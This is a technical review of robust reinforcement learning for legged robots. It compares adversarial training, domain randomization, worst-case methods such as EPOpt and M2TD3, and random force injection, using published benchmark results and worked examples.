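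The paper's text doesn't always match its raw results. According to the text, domain randomization has a better worst case than RARL on every task except HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but in the raw results it has a better worst case only on those three. Standing up is also described as the only task where RARL has a higher average than TD3, but RARL's average is higher on Ant too, at 4,650 compared with 2,600.

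Domain randomization and M2TD3 are the two strongest methods overall, so their order matters most. The last column of the next table gives an estimate of how often resampling would give domain randomization the better average and M2TD3 the better worst case. The estimate uses the published means and standard deviations, and assumes that the errors in the two gaps between the methods, in average and worst-case scores, are independent and normally distributed.

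| Task | Lead of domain randomization in average case (± SE) | Lead of M2TD3 in worst case (± SE) | Estimated share of resamples with this swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,923 ± 110 | 2,303 ± 240 | over 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,169 ± 172 | −180 ± 317 | 29% |
| Hopper | 495 ± 108 | 29 ± 67 | 66% |
| Standing up | 1,341 ± 8,188 | 7,014 ± 12,224 | 40% |
| Walker2d | 300 ± 314 | 896 ± 487 | 80% |

Ant is the only task with strong evidence of a swap in ranking. On Walker2d, M2TD3's worst-case return is two-thirds higher than domain randomization's, but returns vary so much between runs that a single run of domain randomization would beat a single run of M2TD3 about 28% of the time.

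On Ant, the two methods swap order between the two summaries of disturbed performance, which fits what each method is trained to maximize. These results contain no nominal returns, so they don't establish that a high nominal score goes with poor robustness.

### The same methods in an earlier experiment

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) introduced M2TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method…* and compared it with domain randomization on 19 tasks, again with ten training runs each. On seven tasks, domain randomization had the better average and M2TD3 had the better worst case. Domain randomization led on both measures on six other tasks, and M2TD3 led on both on the remaining six.

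Results on the three-property tasks closely match the later results. The swap occurred on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but both gaps were clear only on Ant. Domain randomization again led on both measures on HalfCheetah. M2TD3 now led on both in the standing-up task, which supports the view that the small swap in RRLS was luck.

The results for RARL were less consistent. On Walker2d, Tanabe and colleagues found that RARL did worse than TD3 in both the average case (210 compared with 2,600) and the worst case (0 compared with 170). They built RARL on DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improves on, whereas Zouitine and colleagues built it on TD3. How RARL ranks against TD3 can therefore depend on which learning algorithm RARL is built on.

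The ranking also depends on the range of conditions. With HalfCheetah's friction between 0.1 and 3.0, domain randomization had a worst-case return of 6,760, compared with 5,270 for M2TD3. When the upper limit was raised to 4.0, the two methods nearly tied, at 3,190 and 3,140.

This paper gives nominal returns only for TD3, so it doesn't provide a nominal ranking either, and its results show why guessing one would be unsafe. On Hopper, TD3 scored 3,010 in the environment where it trained but averaged 1,150 over the three-property grid, so it might rank much higher in a nominal comparison. But on Ant, its nominal return was only 3,020, while domain randomization averaged 3,620 over a grid with many unusual body masses.

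### Nominal and disturbed scores of the same policies

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) report returns with and without disturbance for the same policies, which the RRLS results lack. They disturbed only the motor commands. Their method adds a second value network, which estimates the return a policy would earn if an adversary altered its commands from then on. They combined this method with PPO on three tasks and with TD3 on four, using at least ten seeds.

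Their method had the highest nominal return in all seven comparisons and stayed first under each of four disturbances, 28 cases in all. The evidence is favourable, but it comes from the method's own designers, who tuned two of its settings for each task.

The order behind the winner was less stable. Each comparison includes three other methods: the standard algorithm, a version trained with random command noise, and a simplified version of the new method. They form three pairs per comparison, or 21 pairs for each disturbance. (The TD3 comparisons have a fifth entry, left out here because it reports the better of two methods in each column and so may not describe a single set of policies.)

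| Disturbance of the commands | Pairs that swap, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Random errors up to a limit | 5 |
| Errors always at the limit, with random signs | 5 |
| Errors chosen to lower the ordinary value estimate | 8 |
| Errors chosen to lower the value estimate that anticipates further attacks | 14 |

Stronger attacks changed the order more. Under the last attack, two-thirds of the pairs swapped order, more than the half expected if nominal scores were unrelated to scores under attack. On Hopper, standard TD3 had the second-highest nominal return but ranked last under random errors.

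None of these 32 swaps is a clear reversal, because the methods were close to tied before the disturbance, with nominal gaps of at most about 2.1 standard errors. TD3 fell to last place on Hopper, for example, but its nominal lead over the next method had been only 82 points, with a standard error of about 750.

Attacks on sensor readings have changed rankings much more. Without an attack, PPO outscored the adversarially trained ATLA policies on HalfCheetah, but it scored more than 5,000 points below them under the strongest attack in the ATLA paper.

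### Ties that a disturbance breaks

Stress tests can be useful even when they don't reverse a ranking. On Hopper, the PPO version of the method by Nie and colleagues had a nominal return of 3,413 and standard PPO had 3,180. That gap was smaller than its standard error, so the nominal scores gave little reason to prefer either. Under the strongest attack, the returns were 2,575 and 1,473, a gap of nearly five standard errors.

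By contrast, on HalfCheetah the new method led standard TD3 by 2,343 points without disturbance and by 2,051 under random errors, both clear gaps. Under the strongest attack, its lead was only 287 points, with a standard error of about 590. A method that clearly scores best without disturbance may therefore have no measurable advantage in the condition a user cares about.

Ties are especially likely on easy tasks, where several methods approach the maximum score. In the total-correlation study by You and colleagues, a method that rewards predictable movement scored 983 out of 1,000 on a task where a two-legged walker has to stand, and SAC scored 985. But the new method did better than SAC when the researchers added noise to the sensor readings or the motor commands.

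On all eight tasks, the new method had the best or nearly the best score without disturbance, and the best combined score under sensor noise, command noise and small changes in mass. Without disturbance, SAC averaged about 0.90 of the best method's score on each task, so the new method already had a substantial lead over it. The trajectory-entropy study by You and colleagues also reports higher scores and greater robustness to noise and changed dynamics for its own method.

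Reports of changed rankings can also overstate how much changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compares an engineered controller with several learned ones on a task that doesn't involve walking, and describes a "dramatic shift in performance rankings" when noise and disturbances were added. But the tracking errors it reports rose by similar amounts, between 7.6% and 10.5%. Two controllers with increases in that range can swap only if their original errors differed by less than

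$$\frac{1.105}{1.076} - 1 \approx 2.7\%.$$

The engineered controller also kept the lowest tracking error, so any large change in ranking must have been on other measures, such as control effort, where TD3 did best under disturbance.

### Average rank and number of wins

Some researchers compare ranks instead of returns to avoid the problem of different reward scales. *RE-SAC* (2026) ranks four algorithms on four MuJoCo tasks under changes in body mass, body inertia and joint damping, which gives 12 combinations of task and property. Its own algorithm ranked first in four combinations and SAC in two, but SAC had the better average rank (2.42 compared with 2.67).

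The two measures give different results because RE-SAC's performance was uneven. It won all three combinations on Ant, but its average rank in the eight combinations it didn't win was 3.5 out of 4. Someone working only with Ant would reasonably choose a different algorithm from someone working with all four robots.

Ranks also don't show how large or reliable the gaps between algorithms are. Each algorithm had five seeds, but only two produced valid results for HalfCheetah with changed body mass. The evaluation failed in the others at the most extreme masses. That combination still counts as much as any other in the average rank.

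### High scores and falls

Ranking controllers by survival can give a very different order from ranking them by return. Wei and colleagues took controllers with high nominal returns and tested them under changed physics, running each one 16 times per condition. The table shows how often selected controllers stayed upright and moved forward. All of them are ordinary programs written by language models or people.

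| Robot and controller | Nominal return | Torso +20% | Friction −30% | Motors −20% | Gravity +10% | 75 N push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, linear rule found by search | 5,265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Walker2d, rhythmic pattern generator | 4,679 | 100% | 81% | 0% | 88% | not tested |
| Walker2d, SIMBICON | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON designed for speed | 6,315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
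| Humanoid, SIMBICON designed for speed and robustness | 6,027 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

SIMBICON is a walking method from 2007 that switches between a few target poses and adjusts the swinging leg to keep balance. On Walker2d, the controller with the highest return fell under every change (0 out of 16), while the one with the lowest return passed them all (16 out of 16). This difference is too large to be due to chance.

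Among the six walker controllers in the paper's comparison, the controller with the higher return had the lower average success rate in 11 of 15 pairs. The same was true of 21 of 28 pairs among the eight humanoid controllers. Nearly all the controllers had first passed a test for high return, so these figures don't show that return and robustness conflict in general. The only two humanoid controllers that withstood every change came from the sessions where robustness had been requested.

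The ranking of two reinforcement-learning walking policies also reversed under disturbance. The TD3 walker that fell with weaker motors had a nominal return of 4,701. A SAC policy trained on varied physics scored less than 4,231 but passed the same set of tests. The policies differ in both algorithm and training conditions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two factors. Each result also comes from a single training run.

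The humanoid results are evidence that robustness does not require a lower return. The robust controller's return of 6,027 was only 5% below the fragile controller's. It was also 8% above the 5,579 of the SAC humanoid, which often fell when its motors were 20% weaker.

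## Does training against an adversary make controllers robust?

In adversarial training, an opponent disturbs the policy while it learns. This usually makes the policy more robust to disturbances similar to the opponent's, and sometimes to changes in mass and friction. In one 2025 test, adversarial training raised a real humanoid's success rate on five kinds of ground from 64% to 90%. But a policy can learn to beat one opponent and stay weak against others, and training can become unstable.

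### Modelling errors as extra forces

The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance within a limit. A robot that differs from its simulated model moves as if the model were correct and something kept pushing it. Suppose the robot's true masses and inertias are $M + \Delta M$ and the true effects of gravity and rotation are $h + \Delta h$. The equation of motion can then be rearranged to

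$$M\ddot q + h = \tau + G^\top F + w, \qquad w = -\Delta M\,\ddot q - \Delta h.$$

The left side describes the original model, and the whole error appears on the right as an extra force $w$. For example, a Hopper torso that is 20% too heavy has 0.71 kg of extra mass. When the torso accelerates upwards at 10 m/s², the extra mass acts like a downward force of 0.71 × (9.8 + 10) = 14 N on the original body.

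A controller that withstands every force up to some limit therefore withstands every modelling error whose $w$ stays within that limit, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that might differ between simulator and robot. But an adversary can also produce forces that no modelling error would, such as an upward push on the torso at one step and a downward push at the next. Training may then prepare the policy for a harder problem than it will face.

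### Two policies with opposite rewards

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a training method called RARL. At each step, the policy $\mu$ chooses motor commands $a_t$ and the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces $d_t$. The goal is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right].$$

The inner minimum is the policy's return against its worst adversary, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which this return is highest. RARL approximates the solution as follows:

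1. Start with random parameters for both networks.
2. Freeze the adversary, run episodes with both networks active, and update the policy to increase the total reward.
3. Freeze the policy, run new episodes, and update the adversary with the reward's sign reversed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then discard the adversary.

The designer limits the adversary's forces and chooses where they act: on the foot for Hopper, on both feet for Walker2d, and on the torso and both feet for HalfCheetah. Hopper's adversary learned to hold the body back while it was in the air and to lift the foot while it was on the ground. Lifting reduces the foot's grip. If the foot presses down with 100 N, an upward force of 20 N reduces the sideways force it can take before slipping as much as a 20% drop in the friction coefficient would.

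For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. The table shows the return of the best policy from each method when tested without an adversary.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

The learning curves average over all 50 policies, so they are a better guide to typical performance than the best policy is. On average, RARL did better than TRPO on all four tasks, and its results on Hopper varied much less between seeds.

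The researchers then changed torso mass and friction, which had stayed constant in training. RARL's policies kept more of their return than TRPO's, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they also did better under most combinations of the two changes. Training against forces therefore also helped with changes in mass and friction, as the theory predicts. The paper reports these results only as graphs. RARL's policies also did better than TRPO's against new adversaries trained to defeat them.

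RARL did less well in the later RRLS tests, where its average return across changed bodies and floors was lower than plain TD3's on three of five tasks.

### An adversary that changes the commands

RARL requires someone to choose where the adversary pushes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided this choice by letting the adversary interfere with the motor commands. In their first method, NR-MDP, the motors execute a mixture of the policy's command $a$ and the adversary's command $\bar a$:

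$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

In the second, PR-MDP, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to a sudden push and NR-MDP to a change in the robot's mass.

The link with mass follows from the equation of motion. If the adversary always chooses the opposite command, $\bar a = -a$, the motors execute $(1-2\alpha)\,a$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the motors run at 80% strength, which is roughly equivalent to making the whole robot 25% heavier. The adversary can't reproduce every change this way, since it can't directly make the floor slippery or push a body part sideways.

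Tessler and colleagues trained PR-MDP and NR-MDP with DDPG, using five seeds. On most MuJoCo tasks, both did better than DDPG alone, with changed masses and also without any disturbance. PR-MDP worked best on Hopper with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP was harder to tune because small changes in its settings could greatly change the result. On a pole-balancing task, PR-MDP did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task.

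A policy that does well against this kind of adversary can still do poorly on other bodies. Zouitine and colleagues ran NR-MDP's Walker2d policies against the adversaries used in training, and the average return was 5,170. Across the RRLS grid of masses and frictions, the average was only 1,501. Many of those bodies differ from the default by far more than 25%, so the training probably hadn't prepared the policies for them.

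### Overfitting to one opponent

A policy can also fail against the kind of disturbance it trained with. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then topple when the wind stops or comes from the south. An adversary that draws a new random wind at every step doesn't solve the problem, because the forces average out and the robot never faces a lasting wind.

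Vinitsky and colleagues tested for such overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary had high returns against it but very low returns against adversaries from other seeds. Policies trained against three adversaries generally did well against all of them.

The RAP method draws one adversary at random from a small population for each episode. Each adversary adds its own commands to the policy's, up to a quarter of the policy's maximum, and learns only from the episodes in which it takes part. If the policy specializes against one adversary, another can increase its reward by perturbing the commands in a different direction.

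The table shows average returns over ten seeds on eight tests. Each test raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others, a combination not used in training.

| Task | PPO, no adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

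The benefit of using a population of adversaries was large on Hopper and modest on HalfCheetah, but on Ant, five adversaries were no better than one. On Hopper, robustness increased up to three adversaries and then began to decline. Total training was the same in every case, so each adversary in a larger population received less of it, though the experiment doesn't show that this caused the decline.

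Training against a single adversary did not always help. When Vinitsky and colleagues scaled Hopper's torso mass and friction by up to 30%, policies trained against one adversary scored an average of 1,094, compared with 1,182 for PPO alone. The researchers suggest that RARL did better with a single adversary because its designers had carefully chosen where the forces act.

### Searching for the worst body

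M2TD3, the method by Tanabe and colleagues, replaces the adversary's forces with a search over physical properties such as mass and friction. These properties stay constant during an episode, as a real robot's mass usually does, so the adversary can't produce a rapid sequence of implausible forces. With $\omega$ for the properties and $\Omega$ for their allowed range, the goal is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\omega \in \Omega} J(\mu; \omega).$$

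TD3 trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return that will follow an action. In M2TD3, the critic also receives $\omega$, so it can predict how the return would change if, say, the torso were slightly heavier. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of properties and run an episode with them.
2. Update the critic with stored experience from many episodes.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted return under the worst candidate $\hat\omega$.
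4. Adjust that candidate to lower the predicted return.

M2TD3 keeps several candidate worst cases because a robot can have several weak points. For example, a hopper may slip at a friction of 0.2 and trip at 3.0 but run well in between. A search that starts at 0.5 and follows the return downhill would find only the slippery floor. If two candidates become too similar, or one is rarely the worst, the algorithm replaces a candidate with a new random one.

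In the RRLS worst-case tests, M2TD3 clearly outperformed domain randomization only on Ant. M2TD3 prepares a policy only for the properties and ranges that the designer specifies, so it lacks one of the attractions of RARL.

### Why the training can go in circles

All these methods have to solve two problems that affect each other. Suppose a robot leans north by $x$ and the wind blows from the north with strength $y$, with negative values for the south. Leaning into the wind helps, so let the return be $xy$. The policy changes $x$ to raise the return, and the adversary changes $y$ to lower it:

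$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The balanced solution is to stand upright in still air, at $x = y = 0$. But if both update at once, their squared distance from this solution becomes

$$(x+\eta y)^2 + (y-\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance from the solution grows with every update, doubling about every 140 steps when $\eta = 0.1$. If the robot and the wind take turns updating with small steps, they circle the solution without settling on it. The robot leans north, the wind switches to the south, the robot leans south, and the wind switches back. In practice, a penalty for leaning too far can dampen the cycle.

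Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found more serious failures in simple linear systems, where they could calculate exact updates. In their main example, the controller's action is $-Kx$ and the adversary's is $-Lx$, where $x$ is now the system's deviation from its target. The deviation changes by a constant factor at each step:

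$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t.$$

The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. The controller minimizes a cost that increases with the squares of the deviation and the controller's action, and decreases with the square of the adversary's action. The adversary maximizes the same cost, so the last term penalizes it for large actions.

In the first failure, the controller is stable without an adversary. With $K = -4.6$, the factor is 0.63, so deviations die out. An adversary trained against this controller keeps raising $L$, because the damage it does grows faster than its penalty. At $L = 2.47$ the factor reaches 1, and deviations no longer shrink.

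The second failure starts with a controller that can withstand any adversary. With $K = -6.6$, the most harmful adversary has $L = -2.56$, and the factor is −0.65. But when the controller then trains against this fixed adversary, it raises $K$ past −2.92, where the factor reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable. This happens because the adversary is penalized for its actions, and a larger penalty lowers the quantity the controller minimizes. The adversary's action grows with the deviation, so the controller can increase the penalty by allowing large deviations.

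Both failures occurred with exact gradients, so more data wouldn't prevent them. Zhang, Hu and Başar propose training the adversary fully after each small change to the controller. They prove that this reaches the best solution if the initial controller can withstand its worst adversary. To find such a controller, they first reduce how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. After this step, the controller that started at $K = -4.6$ trained successfully even when it and the adversary alternated single updates.

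A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the analysis, noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. This is a serious limitation for walking robots, whose feet hit the ground and slip. RARL also limits the adversary's force and doesn't penalize it for using force, so the second failure wouldn't occur in the same form. The meta-reviewer was more hopeful that the new formulation could inform work on nonlinear systems. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, a follow-up by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, extends the guarantees to controllers that learn from sampled trajectories, but still for linear systems.

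### Adversaries that are too strong

An adversary can also be too strong for the policy to learn anything useful. Making a walker fall is easier than making it walk, so an adversary may improve faster than the policy. If every episode then ends after a few steps, the policy gets little practice at walking. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that an overly strong adversary can make the policy less robust. Tessler and colleagues found that performance dropped when they gave the adversary more updates than the policy. The policy also had fewer updates in that test, so the adversary's strength may not be the only cause.

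In linear systems, the adversary's strength can depend on the penalty on its disturbances. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) shows that if this penalty is too small relative to the damage the disturbances cause, the adversary may choose arbitrarily large ones.

Even if training succeeds, the policy may become overcautious. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can choose physically impossible settings. The controller then sacrifices performance in real conditions to do better in impossible ones. To address this, they train several adversaries and maximize the policy's average return against the worst few. This objective resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR) and gives less weight to the single worst case.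 They report more robust policies than earlier methods produced on several MuJoCo tasks.

When Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid against an adversary that attacked at every step, the policy could detect the attacks and switch to a defensive way of moving. It then performed worse without disturbances than a policy trained with random disturbances. Their own adversary is penalized for each step on which it attacks, and policies trained against it lost much less performance. In a separate test on imitating human movement, a penalty of 0.1 worked best. Much lower penalties led to indiscriminate attacks, and much higher ones made attacks too rare for the policy to learn from.

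### Gains on legged robots

The G1 experiments give the clearest effect sizes on a legged robot. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared three training methods in simulation, both under random disturbances and under attack by an adversary held to the same limits.

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
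| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Adversarial training improved results much more under attack than under random disturbances, where the gain was only three percentage points. In an undisturbed simulator, the average velocity-tracking error fell slightly, from 0.206 to 0.195 m/s. By these measures, a user who expects only random disturbances would gain little.

The gains on the real robot were larger. Across stairs, slopes, grass, gravel and sand, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the policy trained with random disturbances. It did better on every surface, with successes rising from 14 to 18 out of 20 on both gravel and sand. When imitating a 48-second dance, a policy trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 26 seconds, while an adversarially trained one finished. Disturbances from real ground may resemble an attack more than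 independent random errors do. But these results don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

The evidence for pushes is more limited. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) compared two-legged robot policies trained with and without an adversary. The adversarially trained policy responded more evenly to constant forces on the torso from different directions. From the wind example, we would expect this kind of improvement if the adversary had varied its direction.

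In Shi and colleagues' push tests on ANYmal, neither training with random pushes nor training against one adversary protected the robot from a new adversary.

According to *ReACT* (2026), a study of humanoids that carry uneven loads, broad randomization can make a robot follow speed commands less accurately. The G1 results suggest that an adversary that concentrates on a few weak points might avoid some of this loss of accuracy.

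Better rewards can also improve push recovery without an adversary that disturbs the robot. ADP's "adversarial" network only scores the robot's movement. In tests by Lee and colleagues, ADP recovered from pushes in about half the time AMP needed, and in about a quarter of the time needed by the policy that matched reference momentum and foot contacts directly.

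## Does training on many simulated bodies and floors work better?

Policies trained on many simulated bodies and floors usually perform much better under changed conditions than policies trained on one. In a hopper experiment, varied training nearly doubled the mean return across changed conditions. Training only on the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubled the 10th-percentile return and lowered the mean by 5%. But training conditions can vary too much. A two-legged robot trained for payloads of up to 20 kg and almost frictionless floors learned to walk on its knees.

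### How domain randomization works

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over a distribution $p(\xi)$ of physical properties $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi; \xi)\right].$$

The designer has to choose which properties to vary and how far. *SSR* (2026), a method for humanoids that cross difficult terrain, uses these ranges among others:

| Property | Range in training |
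|---|---|
| Mass added to the body | −2 to 12.5 kg |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal |
| Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Delay of commands | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Push every 12 seconds | up to 0.4 m/s |

Many programs draw new values for each episode, but a program that simulates thousands of robots at once doesn't have to. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) draws the foot friction, the torso's centre of mass and the joint sensor errors once for each simulated robot and keeps them throughout training. Every update still covers the full range because it uses data from all the robots.

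A good average can hide a few conditions in which the robot falls, as it did on Hopper in the RRLS tests.

### Learning from the worst episodes

EPOpt, the method whose hopper could carry almost any torso mass between 3 and 9 kg, addresses this weakness. Rajeswaran and colleagues designed it to maximize CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of conditions. Each round of training works as follows:

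1. Draw 240 sets of physical properties from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode with each set.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction $\epsilon$.
4. Update the policy on those episodes alone, using an ordinary policy gradient method.

This invented example uses ten episodes and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The third column gives the returns the hopper would earn with a more cautious gait.

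| Torso mass | Return now | Return with a cautious gait | Used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 kg | 3,100 | 2,950 | no |
| 4.4 kg | 3,350 | 3,200 | no |
| 5.0 kg | 3,450 | 3,300 | no |
| 5.4 kg | 3,500 | 3,350 | no |
| 5.8 kg | 3,550 | 3,400 | no |
| 6.1 kg | 3,500 | 3,350 | no |
| 6.5 kg | 3,400 | 3,250 | no |
| 7.0 kg | 3,200 | 3,050 | no |
| 7.7 kg | 1,200 | 1,700 | yes |
| 8.6 kg | 700 | 1,200 | yes |
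| Mean of all ten | 2,895 | 2,875 | |
| Mean of the worst two | 950 | 1,450 | |

The cautious gait lowers the mean of all ten episodes by 20 points but raises the mean of the worst two by 500 points, so training on the average would discourage it, while EPOpt would favor it. With $\epsilon = 1$, step 3 keeps every episode, and EPOpt becomes domain randomization, which trains on the plain average.

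EPOpt ranks single episodes, so it can't distinguish a difficult body from an unlucky start. It also learns badly if it focuses on the worst episodes from the beginning, because the worst episodes early in training contain few movements worth reinforcing. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used $\epsilon = 1$ for the first 100 rounds and the smaller value for the next 100.

The table gives their results over the grid of torso mass, friction, joint damping and armature. The first row is for the policy trained only at the middle of each range.

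| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean values only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
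| $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Plain averaging accounts for the whole improvement in the mean, from 1,710 to 3,224. But at least a quarter of its results are still at or below 1,928, which is less than the roughly 2,500 a hopper needs to finish an episode without falling. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 90% of results are above 2,848.

The mean drops by only 161 points because the losses and gains nearly cancel out. The median falls by 5%, so the hopper is slightly slower under most conditions, but it now often stays up under the hardest ones. The 5th percentile is only 1,618, so the hopper still falls sometimes. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.05 barely raises the 5th percentile and lowers the mean return by another 174 points. The 10th percentile is lower at $\epsilon = 0.5$ than at 1, which suggests that luck in training affects individual rows.

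### A property that training left out

This grid covers properties that varied in training, so it mostly tests interpolation. In a harder test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied friction, damping and armature but kept the torso at 6 kg throughout training. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training.

A plausible reason is that damping, armature and extra weight all slow the leg's response, so training with one may help with another. But a new disturbance may not resemble any used in training.

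### The cost of throwing episodes away

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, EPOpt simulates 240 episodes per round and learns from 24. Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) reduced this waste in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*. Their program runs a few episodes, fits a curve of return against torso mass, and then simulates mainly the masses with the lowest predicted returns. Uesato and colleagues used a similar idea to search for rare humanoid falls.

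With 60 episodes per round instead of 240, the hopper and half-cheetah performed about as well as with EPOpt. With 30 episodes per round, the hopper became unstable over part of the mass range. Fitting a curve is easy with one or two properties, but Narayanaswami and colleagues expect real robots to need methods that can handle many more.

### A less favourable comparison

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether special methods such as EPOpt improve on plain randomization. They used six tasks, including versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah in which success meant walking 20 metres. Each task had three versions: default, random and extreme. For Hopper, the ranges were:

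| Property | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Body density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The interpolation score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: default training tested on random, default training tested on extreme, and random training tested on extreme. Two of these three rates come from policies trained without variation, so the extrapolation score is a poor measure of what randomization alone achieves.

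Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with versions that add EPOpt or RL². Unlike the other policies in the table, an RL² policy has a memory, and its inputs include its previous action and reward. It keeps the same body for two episodes, so it can learn how that body moves in the first and apply what it learned in the second. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

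| Method | Six tasks, interpolation | Six tasks, extrapolation | HalfCheetah, interpolation | HalfCheetah, extrapolation | Hopper, interpolation | Hopper, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 76.6 | 63.7 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 70.6 | 48.4 | 95.0 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.2 | 59.3 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
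| A2C with RL² | 46.3 | 33.5 | 62.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with RL² | 29.9 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain algorithms generalize better overall. That is a fair judgement of how reliably the methods train, because three of the four special combinations often failed to learn even the default task. But it doesn't fit the fourth, PPO with EPOpt, which had the best scores on both running tasks. It doubled plain PPO's interpolation score on Hopper, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. Its extrapolation leads are less certain, at 1.9 standard errors on HalfCheetah and 1.4 on Hopper.

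EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks where commands can take any value in a range, as motor torques do, and made it worse on the three where the policy chooses from a short list of actions. The test also trained EPOpt for only 15,000 episodes, compared with 48,000 in the original hopper experiment. EPOpt used the first 10,000 for plain averaging and then kept only the worst-performing tenth of the rest, which left 500 episodes for training on hard cases.

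### Random torques instead of random bodies

Choosing a range for every property takes work, and a simulator may not let the designer vary the property that matters. Random force injection largely avoids both problems by adding random forces to one fixed model. Like adversarial training, it relies on modelling errors acting like extra forces.

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) adapted the method from robot arms to four-legged robots in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*. They added a random torque to the output of the spring-like controller at each joint.

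In the basic version, RFI, this torque changes at every control step, so its effects largely average out. Campanaro and colleagues also tried a torque that stays constant for a whole episode, which acts more like a payload. Their ANYmal C robot has a joint stiffness of 80 N·m per radian, so a constant 20 N·m shifts the joint's resting position by 20/80 = 0.25 radians (14 degrees), as would a load exerting the same torque. Their combined method, ERFI-50, applies changing torques to half the simulated robots and constant torques to the rest, and the designer has to set only two limits.

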